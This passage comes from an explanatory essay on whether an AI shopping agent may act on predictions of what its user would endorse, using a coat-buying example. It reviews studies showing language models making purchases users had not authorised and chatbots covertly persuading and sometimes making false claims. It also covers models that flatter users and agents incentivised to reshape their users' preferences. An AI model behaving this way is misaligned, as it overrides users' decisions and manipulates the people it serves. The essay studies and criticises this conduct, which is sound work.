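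A *digital twin* here is a language model given detailed information about one person so that it can predict that person's answers. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) built digital twins from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The twins matched about 69% of their subjects' answers to a standard social survey. When the subjects retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only about 81% of their own earlier answers, so the twins did about 85% as well as the subjects.

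Digital twins have done less well in more varied tests. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) compared people's answers with their twins' answers across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, and found an average correlation of only about 0.2. Detailed personal data helped the twins predict how people differed from one another, but didn't substantially improve predictions of a particular person's exact answers, which an agent needs when choosing a coat for one user. Twins built on better models may be more accurate now, but people answer inconsistently, which would still limit how accurate any twin could appear.

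The 68% for surrogates and the 69% for Park's twins aren't directly comparable, because a yes-or-no question about treatment is easier to guess than a survey question with several possible answers. But they give a rough idea of how often a well-informed observer is wrong about someone's present views. Predicting what the person would think after learning more should usually be harder, because the observer has to predict both the person's current view and how it would change. It could be easier when nearly everyone would react to the truth in the same way, such as when a user has misread a label.

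### What a test of reflective endorsement would need

High accuracy in most of these studies would show that a system could predict what people wanted at the time. Only the conversations about orchards and self-driving cars used judgements that people made after a process designed to help them reflect.

| Study | Whose preferences | What counted as a correct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blair and colleagues | 30 people | Their judgements after a short reflective dialogue |
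| Hyk and Saisubramanian | Simulated users and 30 people | Choices that fit a fixed set of present preferences |
| Patel and colleagues | Simulated users | Actions that fit preferences the researchers wrote |
| *EComAgentBench* | Simulated shoppers | Products that met present requirements |
| Wadi and Ma | No individual's | The lowest unit price |
| Surrogate studies | Patients | Their present answers about imaginary illnesses |
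| Digital twins | Survey participants | Their present answers |

Even the first row measures only limited reflection. Participants thought about examples and heard suggestions, but they didn't learn new facts about the world, try out the results or return a month later. Their judgements might have changed again if they had.

A more direct test would be fairly easy to run with coats. Researchers could recruit shoppers who want to buy Canadian, record each one's instruction and first choice, and have an agent predict what they would choose after learning the facts. The shoppers would then read about the owners, factories and prices in random order, take a few days to think, and choose a coat to keep. The agent's predictions would have to beat the guess that nobody changes their mind. If 80% of shoppers kept their first choice, that guess would be right 80% of the time, so the researchers would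 need to report separately how well the agent identified the 20% who changed their minds.

Such a test could also provide a measured figure to replace the invented one half in the coat example. For a user who has said they care about jobs, coat B remains the best choice if fewer than one in six such people would switch to avoiding American firms on learning who owns it. Coat C is best if the proportion is between one in six and about 71%, and coat D is best above that. An agent could be very good at working out that a user cares about jobs and still not know whether the proportion who would switch is above or below one in six.

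## Whether a predicted endorsement lets the system act without asking

Suppose a future agent passes such a test and can tell, with few mistakes, which coat each shopper would choose after several days' thought. It predicts that the Toronto user would settle on coat C. The user is at work and hasn't looked at any coats yet. It is tempting to reason as follows:

1. The user would endorse an order for coat C on reflection.
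2. So the agent may order coat C now.

This needs another premise, roughly that anyone who correctly predicts what a person would endorse may do it. Stated without qualification, that premise is false. The shop that sells coat C may know from years of records that a customer would be delighted with it, but it still can't charge the customer's card and send the coat without asking.

The agent differs from the shop because the user gave it a card and an instruction. A more plausible premise is that an agent may do what its user would endorse, but only within the decisions the user has handed over. The permission then comes from something the user did, and the prediction only guides how the agent uses it. This seems right for obvious cases like choosing a delivery slot, but it leaves open how much a user hands over by saying "buy Canadian when you can".

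### Consent that nobody gave

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the standard objection in "The Original Position" (1973), a review of John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls had defended his principles as the ones people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Card players might have accepted a rule proposed before the game, but that doesn't entitle one of them to enforce it halfway through. Someone who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before learning what it was worth, doesn't have to sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

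A defender of reflective preferences can answer the painting example. The owner would have agreed on Monday only out of ignorance, and would not have agreed if better informed. The card game is harder to answer, because well-informed players might all think the rule is good without having adopted it. Their approval would be an excellent reason to propose the rule, but they would still have to agree to it before it applied.

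In medicine, predicted consent can stand in for actual consent when nobody can get the patient's answer in time. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency on the assumption that the patient would agree, but if the patient is awake, they have to ask, however sure they are of the answer. An AI agent shopping for a coat can usually reach its user by phone before buying, so this justification rarely applies to it.

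### Berlin's "real" selves

Isaiah Berlin described how political coercion can follow when predicted choices replace actual ones. In his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty", he distinguished negative liberty, or freedom from interference, from positive liberty, or being one's own master. Positive liberty is an attractive ideal, but it can lead people to divide the self into a rational part that should rule and an impulsive part that needs discipline. Somebody who claims to know what the rational part wants can then ignore people's actual wishes and coerce them "in the name, and on behalf, of their 'real' selves".

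Berlin accepted that coercion sometimes benefits the person coerced, but he objected to pretending that it isn't coercion. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to treat what someone would choose if they were a different person as what they actually choose.

Suppose the user picks coat B, but the agent orders C because it predicts that a wiser user would have chosen it. If the agent reports that it overruled the user for their own good, the user at least knows what to object to. But if it reports that it bought what they really wanted, it can treat any complaint as a sign that they haven't reflected enough, so nothing the actual user says could show that the agent was wrong.

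The comparison with tyranny shouldn't be pushed very far in a case about a coat. The regimes that worried Berlin also tended to claim that everyone's real self wanted the same thing, whereas a reflective preference belongs to one user and can be unusual. His warning also applies most strongly when the agent would be ignoring an actual wish, and a user who has never thought about B and C has made no decision for the agent to override.

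An agent that doesn't override a user's decision can still *bypass* one that the user would have wanted to make. *Paternalism* means overriding or bypassing a person's own decision for that person's good. When an agent settles an open question, it bypasses the user only if the user wanted to decide that question, and people differ on this even for minor choices such as socks.

### The right to get it wrong

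In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill described someone about to cross a bridge that others know is unsafe, with no time to warn them. Mill thought a bystander could seize the person and turn them back without really infringing their liberty, because they don't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, he thought the person crossing is the one who can judge whether the trip is worth it, so others should warn them and then let them go.

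The man who wanted gin and had petrol in front of him is like the person on the unsafe bridge, but a user who chooses coat D after hearing all about Winnipeg is more like someone who has been warned about the bridge and wants to cross anyway. The user may regret the choice, and the agent may be able to predict that. On Mill's view the choice is still the user's. Yudkowsky similarly thought a human helper should accept Fred's answer if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees.

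Mill also thought that people get better at choosing by doing it. A user who buys D and finds the lining torn by February learns something about cheap coats, and perhaps about how much they mind. An agent that prevents every such mistake leaves its user's preferences untested and loses evidence it could have learned from. The argument is weaker when the user has bought a bad coat three winters in a row, because they would probably learn little from buying another.

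### Why an agent has to infer something

An agent still has to infer some of what the user wants, because no instruction specifies everything. If it acted only on explicit decisions, it would have to ask about the colour, the shop, the delivery slot and what counts as Canadian. The simulated assistant that asked before every action needed more than 22 questions to make breakfast, and most people would rather make it themselves than answer that many.

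Constantly asking questions can also be disrespectful to the user. Someone who delegates their shopping has decided not to think about it, and an agent that keeps handing the choices back ignores that decision. So Dworkin's objection doesn't count against every inference, because a user who never consented to coat B in particular did consent to someone else choosing.

Users can also give permission in advance. The Toronto user could tell the agent to use its judgement on any returnable purchase under $50 and to ask about the rest. The agent would still be predicting what the user wants when it buys a $30 hat, but it would have the user's permission to act on that prediction.

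### What an inferring robot gains and how it loses it

An early formal treatment supports both sides of this dispute. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, modelled a person who gives a robot a series of orders. The person knows what they want, the robot doesn't, and the robot may disobey. The person usually gives good orders but sometimes slips:

*P*(order *a*) ∝ exp(*Q*(*a*) ÷ β)

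Here *Q*(*a*) is how good action *a* really is for the person. If β is close to zero, the person nearly always orders the best action, and if β is very large, they order at random. (This β therefore runs the opposite way from the one in inverse reward design, where a large value meant a skilled designer.) The *autonomy advantage*, Δ, measures what the person gains from a robot that thinks for itself:

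Δ = expected value of (reward from the robot's action − reward from the order)

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that infers a person's preferences from all their orders, then does what is best on average given what it has inferred, will do at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys. This is because the robot can still follow the latest order if nothing looks better. Always obeying is the best policy only if the person never makes mistakes.

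In the coat example, suppose past orders make the agent 90% sure that the user cares about jobs and leave a 10% chance that they care about Canadian ownership instead. On the earlier scale, coat B is worth 80 and coat A is worth 30 to a user who cares about jobs. The scores are reversed for a user who cares about ownership. The user now orders coat A. If users order the coat that suits them best 80% of the time, the order lowers the probability of the jobs motive from 90% to 69%. Coat B is then worth about 65 on average and coat A about 45, so the agent expects to gain about 19 points by disobeying.

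But the agent considered only two motives. Perhaps the user ordered A because it is the only coat with long enough sleeves, and B would be 70 points worse for them. If the chance of a reason like this is above about 22%, the expected loss from buying B is larger than the expected gain, and the agent should buy A.

Milli and colleagues found the same weakness in their model. A robot that doesn't know about some of the things a person cares about obeys too little, and can do worse than one that always obeys. A robot that also considers irrelevant features obeys more often, and still does better than one that always obeys. They therefore suggest giving robots a model with more features than seem necessary, so that the robots err towards obedience.

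They also studied a simpler robot that picks whichever preferences make the person's orders most likely, without assuming beforehand that some preferences are likelier than others. This robot should nearly always follow the first order it receives. If it calculates that it should disobey that order, this suggests its model is missing something, and it can obey instead. An agent could use a similar check: if its model can't account for anybody ordering coat A, the model is probably wrong.

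But the theorems can't settle whether the agent may overrule its user. They count only the value of the outcome and give no weight to the person having made the choice. They assume that the person has fixed preferences and knows them, which may not be true of someone who has never compared Winnipeg with Chicago. They also allow the robot only to obey or disobey, although the obvious response to a surprising order for coat A is to ask about it.

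### Doing what the user means and checking

Some alignment researchers have proposed building that response into an agent's basic aim, an approach called "do what I mean and check". The agent tries to follow instructions as the person intended them, rather than serve the person's deeper values directly, and confirms its interpretation before doing anything consequential. A good secretary who is certain that her boss hates the Monday meeting still asks before cancelling it.

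This policy was designed mainly for AI systems that are far more capable than a shopping agent and whose mistakes might be impossible to undo. It is appealing because the agent only has to understand what people mean by their words, which is easier than working out what would be good for them, and because the person can correct it along the way. For the coats, the agent might ask, "I took 'Canadian' to mean sewn in Canada, so the $310 coat fits, but the company behind it is American-owned. Shall I order it?"

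Under this policy, the agent can still predict what the user would endorse on reflection. It mentions the American owner because it predicts that the user might care, but it leaves the decision to the user. Checking works badly when the agent doesn't notice that an instruction is ambiguous, as language models often don't. It also works badly when the agent checks so often that users approve everything unread, because the agent then learns very little from their approval.

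### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published with the 29 October 2026 revision, OpenAI explains that its models increasingly need to use judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision adds guidance on using conversations, memories and other context to understand people's intentions and preferences.

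*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the revised Spec that also addresses predicted endorsement almost directly. In it, OpenAI warns equally against models that follow instructions only literally and models that privately decide what someone "really" wants, "risking paternalism or worse". A model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. It may point these things out, for example to a user who might regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of the user's choice "as a decision the user has already made".

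That rules out ordering coat C for a user who asked for B. It helps less when a user said only "buy Canadian", because the agent has to choose something and the user has made no decision for its prediction to replace. Mowshowitz complains more generally that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and teach little about difficult cases. The angry email example is arguably one of them, since hardly anyone would object to a model asking "are you sure?".

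OpenAI wants models to follow a chain of command instead of pursuing the good of humanity on their own initiative. It says that if it trained models to obey or disobey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Berlin would probably have recognised this worry, although a chain of command that begins with OpenAI still gives the company a lot of power.

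Anthropic released a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training, according to *Claude's new constitution* (2026). *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several, but someone who asks for help with an essay's flow probably doesn't want its content changed. The constitution also says Claude should not assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

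Their programming examples apply well to shopping. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. If it disagrees with how the user wants a bug fixed, it can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it the user's way. An agent following this advice would mention that coat B has an American owner and then buy B if the user still wanted it.

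Askell and Carlsmith use predicted endorsement for a different purpose, which is to help Claude decide how much to do for someone who has already asked for help. They consider it acceptable for people to rely on Claude in ways those people would endorse on reflection, so a person who asks for code doesn't have to sit through a programming lesson. They also list unnecessary check-ins and clarifying questions during simple tasks among the ways Claude can be annoying.

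OpenAI and Anthropic both want models to consider what users would say on reflection, but neither treats that prediction as permission to overrule users. OpenAI is more explicit about this, while Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgement. Neither gives a rule for when a decision is important enough to ask the user about. These documents describe how the companies want models to behave, and models don't always behave that way.

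### What agents do when they could ask

Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, tested how far shopping agents go without confirmation. They built scenarios around hotel reviews and real shoppers' reviews, such as those of someone who keeps complaining about fit. Each scenario started with a suitable product, good evidence about the shopper's main concern, the freedom to return it, a normal price and no rush. The researchers then changed one feature, or occasionally two. Fifteen people played the shopper across 270 cases and chose the most they would let an agent do.

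| Case | Don't buy | Confirm first | Buy automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything favourable | 6% | 52% | 41% |
| Poor match for the shopper's taste | 24% | 47% | 29% |
| Unexplained bargain from an unrated seller | 39% | 37% | 24% |

Even when everything was favourable, most answers withheld permission to buy automatically. The participants had no particular objection to the product, and about half of the answers asked only for confirmation. This is direct evidence that people distinguish wanting a product from giving the system permission to buy it.

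Shimizu and colleagues told sixteen language models that the user had delegated a purchase and didn't want interruptions unless necessary. The models bought in 39% to 87% of the cases where the participant hadn't authorised it. They asked for confirmation only 4% of the time, compared with 50% for the participants. When told that a product was a poor match for the shopper's taste, they still went ahead 89% of the time across all sixteen models.

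This is partly because the prompt pushed the models to finish the purchase. Under the most cautious instructions, all of them held back when the evidence was weak. Their caution about final sales depended especially on the wording. For clothes, they declined 92% of non-returnable purchases under cautious wording and 17% under permissive wording. They followed a stated price limit much more consistently, buying freely up to the limit and almost never above it, which is another reason for users to put numbers in their instructions.

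As an alternative to always asking, Shimizu and colleagues added a separate model that checked whether the product information answered the shopper's main concern. It stopped every purchase based on weak evidence, and under the most permissive wording it led to 181 confirmation requests, compared with 657 for always asking. The check targeted a flaw the researchers had planted, so it might do less well in a real shop.

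The participants often disagreed about which purchases the system should make without asking. A simple statistical model trained on 30 to 40 of one person's answers predicted whether that person would allow other automatic purchases, with a median accuracy of 79%. But always guessing "no" would be right about two-thirds of the time, because participants allowed automatic purchases in only about a third of cases. For the one participant who labelled every case, what the model learned from answers about clothes was nearly useless for predicting answers about hotels.

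The participants were role-playing, came from the researchers' own network, and included two of the authors. But Shimizu and colleagues also cite a survey of 25,590 people that is consistent with their findings. In it, 74% said they would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase by itself.

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) studied conversations rather than purchases in *HumanAgencyBench*. They used language models to simulate users in 3,000 tests of 25 models, covering six behaviours that they think support people's control over their own lives. Some tests left out crucial information to see whether the model would ask for it. Each answer in these tests started with ten points and lost four if the model's questions missed the most important gap. In other tests, the user asked the model to make a major life decision and promised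 to act on the answer.

Two of the behaviours illustrate the difference between correcting a user's facts and changing their values. In one set of tests, the user's message contained a false claim, and a good answer corrected it without being asked. In another, the user cared enough about something unconventional, such as palindromes, to give up money for it, and a good answer helped them pursue it instead of steering them back towards the money. Paying $120 more for a coat because of where it was made is the same kind of choice, though a less unusual one.

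Sturgeon and colleagues found that the models they tested gave low to moderate support for human agency overall. Anthropic's models scored best across the six behaviours but worst at leaving users' values alone, so a model can be good at asking questions and still nudge people towards conventional choices. More capable models didn't consistently score higher. The models are now old, and the scoring reflects a view about what helps people. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that an experienced user may prefer a good guess to a question.

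### Four things that matter for the coats

The case for acting without asking depends on how confident the agent is, how burdensome it is to ask, whether the user can undo the result, and whether the open question concerns a fact or a value. These considerations can conflict.

| Situation | Confidence | Cost of asking | Reversible? | Open question | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
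| Canadian jam at $6 or imported at $5 | Fairly high | High for a $1 difference | Hardly matters | Minor value | Buy the Canadian jam and list it |
| User names coat A, thinking Canadians sewed it | High | Low | Yes | Fact | Tell them before ordering |
| Coat B or coat C | Low | Low | Yes | Value | Ask |
| Coat C in a final sale that ends tonight, user asleep | Moderate | High | No | Both | Probably wait |

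The agent's confidence in its prediction doesn't settle whether it should ask. It may be 95% sure that the user who asked for coat A would switch to B on learning about Vietnam, but it should still tell them first, because they named a specific coat and telling them takes one sentence. The same confidence would be enough for choosing between jars of jam. The agent can estimate the value of asking with the calculation described earlier, but it should also consider whether the user would mind not having been asked.

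An agent can need much less confidence to act when the action is reversible. Suppose a sale cuts coat C from $420 to $294, and the user would otherwise buy B for $310. Buying C saves $16 if the user would want it. If the shop accepts returns for $8 in postage, a mistaken purchase costs $8, so on money alone the agent needs to be only a third sure that the user would want C. If the sale is final and the user can't resell the coat, a mistake costs $294, and the agent needs to be about 95% sure.

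A returns policy can also make an agent's guess look better than it was. Returning a coat takes time, and once the parcel is open, people keep things they would never have chosen. An agent that treats every unreturned coat as an endorsement will become more confident without becoming more accurate. If it relies on returns, it should at least make them easy and tell the user which choice it made for them.

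A system may be confident about a fact or about how the user would weigh competing values. Ruling out coat A requires only a fact about Vietnam and an aim the user already has, but choosing C over B requires predicting how the user would settle a conflict between ownership and price. The user is entitled to make that decision even if the system could predict it very accurately.

The line between facts and values isn't always clear. The answer to "Is coat A Canadian?" depends on whether ownership counts, so an agent that treats the question as purely factual could settle a value question by accident. It is safer to report that a Canadian company owns the brand and that workers in Vietnam sewed the coat, and let the user decide whether the coat counts as Canadian.

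An agent may predict that a user would prefer coat C to coat B and be wrong. If it asks which to order and the user says "you pick", it can order coat C based on the same prediction. It has learned nothing new about which coat the user would prefer, but it now has their permission to guess.

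## When the system influences the reflection it is meant to predict

The order and wording of an agent's descriptions can change a user's answers even when nobody is trying to steer the user. An agent that also explains and advises has much more influence, and it helps form the preferences people will later use to judge it.

Suppose two agents each predict what 100 "buy Canadian" shoppers would want after learning about trade. The first predicts that they would all keep the instruction, leaves them to read a neutral briefing, and is right about 70. The second predicts that they would all drop it, talks to them itself, and is right about 90 because it is persuasive. A developer who rewarded agents for accurate predictions would favour the second. The coat experiment proposed earlier avoids this problem because the shoppers learn the facts from the researchers, not the agent.

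### Three ways to explain trade

Yudkowsky's "distance" raised the question of whether an agent may act on how a course in economics would change its user's preferences. Now suppose the agent is about to order coat B, but first spends five minutes teaching the user the economics of trade. The user says "fine, forget the Canadian thing", and the agent orders coat D for $190 instead. A month later the user is still happy with the decision. Whether this counts as endorsement depends on what the agent said and why.

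A balanced explanation would cover the gains from cheap imports, the garment workers who lose their jobs, and the use of a boycott in tariff talks. It should probably also cover what happens to those who lose out. The economist Stantcheva found that people who believe other policies can help those hurt by trade do not oppose free trade, even if they are convinced that it harms some people. If the explanation mentions only that governments *could* compensate garment workers, and not whether they do, it may therefore omit the fact that would decide the user's view.

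If the user heard all this and still dropped the instruction, their approval counts for a lot because they made an actual decision. But that decision applies only from then on, and wouldn't have justified ordering D before the conversation. The user might also agree with the lesson but be annoyed that the system gave them one when they wanted a coat.

Now suppose everything the agent says is true, but it leaves out the garment workers and the tariff talks. The user's approval then shows only what they think after hearing half the case. The agent could add the missing facts and ask again. If the user still wanted D, their approval would count about as much as it would after a balanced explanation.

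Selective facts don't always push people in the expected direction, either. *Can Evidence-Based Information Shift Preferences Towards Trade Policy?* (Alfaro, Chen and Chor, 2026) reports survey experiments with about 18,000 Americans between 2018 and 2022. Some read a short, accurate summary of research on one effect of trade. Those who read that Chinese imports had eliminated manufacturing jobs became more protectionist. But those who read that trade had created service jobs or lowered prices also became more protectionist, by a third to a half as much. Alfaro and colleagues think that any mention of trade reminded people of existing worries about jobs and China. The effect came mainly from people who spent little time on the text and from attentive Republicans. Canadian shoppers may react differently, but an agent shouldn't assume that facts about cheap imports would make its user drop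 the instruction. It also isn't clear that a user who becomes more committed to the instruction after a quick read is reflecting any better.

In the last variation, the company that operates the agent earns $30 when a user buys coat D and $5 when they buy coat B. Even if the agent gives the same balanced explanation word for word, the company can influence sales by choosing who hears it. Suppose it has 500 users who buy Canadian and 500 who buy whatever is cheapest, and the explanation changes the minds of a fifth of each group. If everyone hears it, 100 people switch in each direction. If only the first group hears it, 100 people switch to imports and nobody switches back. The company's profit doesn't make the argument worse, so within a single fair conversation the user's approval might seem to count as much as before. But the company has still moved 100 customers towards the coats that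 earn it more, and a user who learned this might want to hear the case again from somebody else.

### Who has to approve of the change

Nora Ammann's workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) argues that some changes in people's values are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems could go wrong by causing illegitimate changes or preventing legitimate ones. It is hard to find a test that tells the two kinds of change apart.

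One candidate test, approval by the *earlier self*, rules out too much. It counts a change as legitimate only if the person would have approved of it beforehand. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024), in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for at least two months. A committed believer might well have refused that change in advance, yet it seems an improvement. A user who avoids a country's goods because they despise its people might also refuse to be talked out of it.

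The test also permits too much. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, and his AI assistant could motivate him to become one. The test permits this because Derek approves of it beforehand, even though he will hate being a poet once he is one.

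Approval by the *later self* has the opposite weakness, since the more effectively a system manipulates a user, the more likely it is to pass this test. Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If his AI system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The later Bob approves, just as the user who bought coat D approves in all three versions of the trade conversation. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that when AI-generated content pulls people's desires away from their deeper values, it feels to them like a change in authentic preference.

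A more promising test is whether the person would approve of the *process* if they knew everything about it. Many users would be content with the balanced explanation but would object if they learned that the agent had left out the garment workers or that its operator earned a commission. However, nobody can know everything about an explanation without hearing it, and by then it may have changed their mind. The test works better if "everything" covers only facts such as who started the conversation, what the agent left out and who paid its operator.

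Even then it has counterexamples. Someone might join a sect that openly promises to cut them off from their friends and have them repeat its doctrine until they believe it. They know exactly what will happen and approve, but that doesn't seem to make their new beliefs more trustworthy. Conversely, a smoker might decide to quit after a doctor shows them a photograph of a diseased lung. If they later learn that the doctor chose the most frightening of 40 photographs, they may resent the trick, but it would still be odd to say that they don't really want to quit.

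Ammann suggests looking at how far the person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. A user who asked about trade, chose what to read and could say "that's enough" largely directed the change themselves. This test helps with the sect, which makes it hard to leave, but less with a video service that recommends one clip after another. Nobody forces the viewer to click, but they may still end up with interests they never set out to acquire.

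### Wanting only what one can get

People's preferences can also change without any persuasion. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster described how people can stop wanting what they can't have, which he called *adaptive preferences*. The title comes from the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, because the fox doesn't choose to change its mind and doesn't notice why it has. The reconciliation to deprivation that Sen described is a serious case of the same thing.

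An agent can produce adaptive preferences by controlling what the user sees. Suppose it stops showing coats above $250 because the user rarely buys them. After two winters, the user says that Canadian-made coats are overrated and that coat D suits them perfectly. Their approval is sincere and the agent never lectured them, but it helped make them content with D by hiding the alternatives.

Elster also suggested a way to tell adaptation from learning. Someone who has learned from experience usually keeps the new preference when their options widen again, whereas an adaptive preference may reverse. The agent could show the user coat C at a price they can easily afford. If their old enthusiasm returns, they had probably only adjusted to what was on offer. If it doesn't, they may have learned something about coats, or they may just have got used to D.

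The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences" (2009) that many adaptive preferences are rational, and that the person's own endorsement separates these from the rest. A user who can't afford coat C, knows that this is why they stopped wanting it, and is glad to have stopped seems to have made no mistake. But endorsement can adapt too, since someone who has given up hope of better options may also have given up the standards by which they would object.

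### Measured persuasion and regret

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested something close to the commission case. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search engine, and others used a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

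| Method of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine lists sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot lists them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

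The chat format by itself made little difference to what people chose, but instructing the chatbots to persuade had a large effect. The warning and labels had no statistically significant effect on people's choices, so telling the Toronto user about the commission might not protect them much. The tactics most strongly associated with successful persuasion were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly. These tactics resemble the selective explanation of trade, though the chatbots also occasionally made false claims.

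Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. That may be too strong, since most people in every group preferred a dollar to the book they had picked. But the result is still a problem for anyone who relies on later approval. The chatbots promoted books chosen at random, and most of the people who kept their book still wanted it after learning which books were sponsored. If the chatbots had promoted different books, many of these people would presumably have kept a different one.

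Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, they were also no worse than the others on average. A shop would be more likely to promote whatever earned it the most. The experiment covered a single session with a cheap product, so it doesn't show how well a chatbot could sell a $420 coat, or what happens after a year of advice.

Evidence on regret comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers, most of them from Anthropic or the University of Toronto, looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values, and for signs that this had happened.

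Such signs were rare. Users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and to have taken an action that didn't fit their values in 0.018% (about 270 conversations in the sample). Many users in the second group had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, and expressed regret with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Most users who had adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories about people watching them, kept believing them and expressed no regret.

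Regret is therefore a poor warning sign, because it seems to follow a bad result more reliably than a bad change of mind. Sharma and colleagues also saw only single conversations, so they missed anyone who regretted something later and didn't return to say so. They found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements, but a user whose values had shifted might see nothing to complain about. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for such harm, compared with under 1% for software. The risk in conversations about coats is presumably closer to that for software, unless the agent starts discussing the user's values.

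In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with at least moderate potential for harm got a higher share of positive ratings than average. So did those in which users had adopted distorted beliefs, while those in which users had taken actions they regretted got a below-average share. A company that trained its agent on ratings given right after a conversation might therefore reward some of the influence it should worry about.

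### Choosing whose scores to add up

Carroll and colleagues offer a mathematical model of this problem. In a standard model of an AI system's decisions, a single reward function scores every outcome. Their *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process* lets the scoring change. At each step *t* there is a state of the world *s*, a state of the person's mind θ, and an action *a* that the AI takes. The action can affect both the world and the person:

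*T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ)

The transition function gives the probability of each possible next pair of states, given the current pair and the action. Each θ has its own reward function, so a person can score the same coat differently before and after a conversation. The designer has to decide which scores the AI should maximise.

Suppose the agent buys the user one piece of clothing a month, and the user scores purchases as follows (the numbers are invented):

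| | Canadian-made | Imported |
|---|---|---|
| User who wants to buy Canadian | 5 | −10 |
| Same user after persuasion | 2 | 8 |

The agent can keep buying Canadian, which earns 5 points a month. Or it can buy an import in the first month, which the user hates, while persuading them to like imports from then on. Over *n* months, this second plan earns −10 + 8(*n* − 1) points. The two plans earn the same over six months, and persuasion earns more over any longer period. So an agent that maximises the user's satisfaction at each moment will try to change the user if it expects to serve them for long enough. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases with two possible sets of preferences and a permanent switch between them. If the best long-run average satisfaction is higher after the switch than without it, an agent with a long enough horizon will cause the switch.

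They compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each.

| Objective | Preferences that score the outcome | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Persuades the user if that pays off in the long run |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Persuades the user even for a single purchase |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Ignores later changes of mind, including good ones, and pushes Derek into poetry |
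| Natural shifts reward | Those the user would have had without the AI | Can't help the user improve on that path, and can still push Derek |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The user's now, looking one step ahead | Still favours tricks that work at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the user |
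| ParetoUD | Every set the user could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Coherent extrapolated volition is a form of privileged reward, because it gives authority to the preferences of idealised people. Training language models on people's ratings of finished answers is closest to final reward, which may help explain why models flatter their users.

Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD requires the AI to do at least as well as inaction according to every set of preferences the user could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved by one set of preferences without giving a worse result by another. If inaction would leave the user buying only Canadian clothes, persuasion fails because the present user scores imports at −10. Finding the same Canadian coat for $20 less would pass, since both versions of the user would welcome it. The objective handles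 uncontroversial help well, but it would rarely let an agent do anything that might change a user's mind about trade.

A better formula is unlikely to solve this, because the same invented scores could describe someone with an irrational fear of foreign goods whom the agent helps to overcome it. The persuasion would then seem kind. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, whose story can be changed so that the influence seems desirable while the mathematics stays identical. They conclude that designers must either be very cautious or judge which kinds of influence are acceptable. Their examples are simple, but real cases should be harder, because in the examples the AI knows exactly what people want and how their wants will change.

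### Governing the path of preferences

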